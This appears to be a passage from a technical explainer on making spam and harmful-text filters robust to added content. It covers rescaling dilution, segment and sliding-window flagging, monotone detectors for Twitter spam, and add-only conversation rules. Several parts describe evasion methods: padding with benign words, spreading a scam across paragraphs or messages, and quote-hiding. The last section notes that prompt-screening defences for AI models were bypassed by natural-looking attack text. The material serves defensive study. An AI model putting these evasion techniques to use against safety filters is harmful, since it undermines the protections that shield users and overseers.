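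**Averaging and rescaling.** Like attention, much simpler filters can dilute evidence as a text grows. Text classifiers often rescale a message's word counts so that their squares add up to 1, which keeps long messages from scoring high just because they are long. Suppose a message has four different words, two with a weight of 1 and two with a weight of 0. After rescaling, each word has a value of 0.5, so the weighted sum is 1. If the sender adds 12 new words with a weight of 0, each value falls to 0.25 and the sum falls to 0.5. With a bias of −0.8, the score drops from 0.2 to −0.3, even though no weight is negative.

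Rescaling by fixed numbers doesn't cause this problem. Fleshman and colleagues kept batch normalization in their image classifiers, which after training multiplies each value by one constant and adds another. They argue that this preserves the non-negative constraint, which is true as long as the multipliers are not negative.

A filter could ignore quoted text so that people can report a scam without being blocked. The courier's warning would pass, but scammers could hide all 13 words of their own message from the filter by adding two quotation marks.

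### Flagging a text if any part is flagged

Screening a text in parts and flagging it if any part looks harmful seems a natural defence against added content. Jorgensen and colleagues tried several ways of dividing emails. The simplest was to cut each message in half. This relies on the fact that spammers usually put good words at the beginning or end to keep the message readable.

They attacked half of the spam messages by adding 500 good words to each. They set the filter's threshold so that 90 percent of flagged messages were spam. The last column estimates the detection rate for the attacked half, assuming the filter still caught 97.2 percent of the other half.

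| Good words | All spam caught | Attacked spam caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | – |
| 500 appended | 67.3% | 37% |
| 500, spread through the message | 50.6% | 4% |

Cutting a message in half gives no guarantee even against appended text, because the middle moves when the message gets longer. If a sender appends 500 good words to a 100-word spam message, the first half contains the whole spam message and 200 of the good words.

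Fixed-length blocks, counted from the start, would be safer because appended text can't change a block that is already full. But a single word added at the front shifts the contents of every block.

Suppose a filter checks every run of, say, 20 consecutive words and flags a message if it flags any run. Adding text before or after a message leaves its original runs intact, so a flagged message stays flagged. The filter also gives some protection against edits in the middle. If a long scam contains five flagged runs that don't overlap, inserting, deleting or replacing one word can alter at most one of them, so at least one survives any four edits. In general, the certificate covers one edit fewer than the number of non-overlapping flagged runs.

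Longer runs give the filter more context but weaken this certificate. A 200-word message contains ten non-overlapping runs of 20 words, which could certify up to nine edits, but only two of 100 words, which could certify one. Each additional run also adds a chance of a false alarm, as each additional shortened copy does in erase-and-check.

None of this helps when the harm is spread across the text. A sender could mention the waiting parcel in one paragraph, discuss delivery delays in the next few, and ask for the customs fee at the end. A real courier might write any of these paragraphs, so a filter that checks them one at a time may flag none of them. The certificate is still correct, because it applies only to texts with a flagged part. The sender could also divide the scam among several messages if the filter screens each one separately. Checking the whole text as well as its parts may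 catch some of these scams, but the sender can then try to lower the whole text's score by adding good words.

Jorgensen and colleagues had more success when they ignored the position of words and sorted them into three groups: words typical of spam, words typical of legitimate mail, and neutral words. Good words then stay out of the spam group, and spreading them through a message has no more effect than appending them. This is close to a filter without negative weights, which ignores good words. But their model combined the groups' scores in an average weighted towards the highest score, so low scores in the other groups could still pull the result down. A strict "any group" rule, with no negative weights for the spam words, would remove this weakness.

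### Senders, links and text that can't be changed

Add-only guarantees fit text screening better when they apply to information that the sender can't freely rewrite. Chen and colleagues built detectors for Twitter spam that use features of this kind. To find out what is expensive for spammers, they studied 6,125 offers of Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with more followers cost more. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost an average of $1,598, compared with $298 for those listed with longer names.

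They therefore required that the suspicion score never rise as an account gains followers or gets older, and never fall as its name gets longer. Spammers can still lower their scores, but they have to wait or pay for a better account. For spam links, the constrained features describe the networks of servers and redirects behind them. Criminals buy and resell web traffic through these networks, so a single spammer has little control over them.

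| Detector | Trees | Spam caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam accounts | Ordinary | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Spam accounts | Monotone | 86.7% | 2.7% |
| Spam links | Ordinary | 99.0% | 1.5% |
| Spam links | Monotone | 99.4% | 1.7% |

The constraint hurts performance far less here than it did on the TREC mail, partly because it applies to only six of the 15 account features and seven of the 25 link features. The number of hashtags, for example, is unconstrained in the link detector, so the monotonicity proof doesn't cover a spammer who changes it. The type of model also matters. A linear model with non-negative weights caught only 70.1 percent of spam accounts, and on links it had a false positive rate of 18.6 percent.

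Some of the constrained features are still easy to lower. For example, a spammer can reduce the ratio of links to tweets by posting tweets without links. Chen and colleagues class this feature as cheap to change and use other properties, such as stability, to limit its effect. A count of tweets with links would be safer, since posting more tweets can't reduce it.

The links in a message also form a set, so a filter could treat them as MalSets treats an app's features. It would score each link separately and keep the highest score, so adding links to well-known sites could never lower the result. Herzog and colleagues mention web addresses, PDF files and browser extensions as other inputs with set-like features. A sender can still replace a suspicious link with a new one, so the score should depend on something harder to replace, such as the network behind the link. The same approach would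 work for a list of attachments.

In some systems, users can add to a text but can't change what is already there. Customer service tickets and chat services, for example, may keep earlier messages in a form that the user can't edit. If a filter flags a conversation whenever it would flag any opening part of that conversation, later messages can't remove the flag. The guarantee covers only that conversation, so a user can start a new one and phrase the request differently. The rule also makes false alarms permanent, so a novelist who gets flagged for a question about poisons can't clear the flag by explaining that it was for a book.

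### Evidence for filters in use

Kramár and colleagues report measured error rates for their Gemini probes, not certificates, as do Virus Bulletin's reviews of commercial email filters. Such tests can cover paraphrases and translations if the testers include them, but senders can change their methods afterwards. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, some prompt-screening defences looked for the meaningless strings of words that early automated attacks added to prompts. Later attacks got past these defences by producing natural-looking text.
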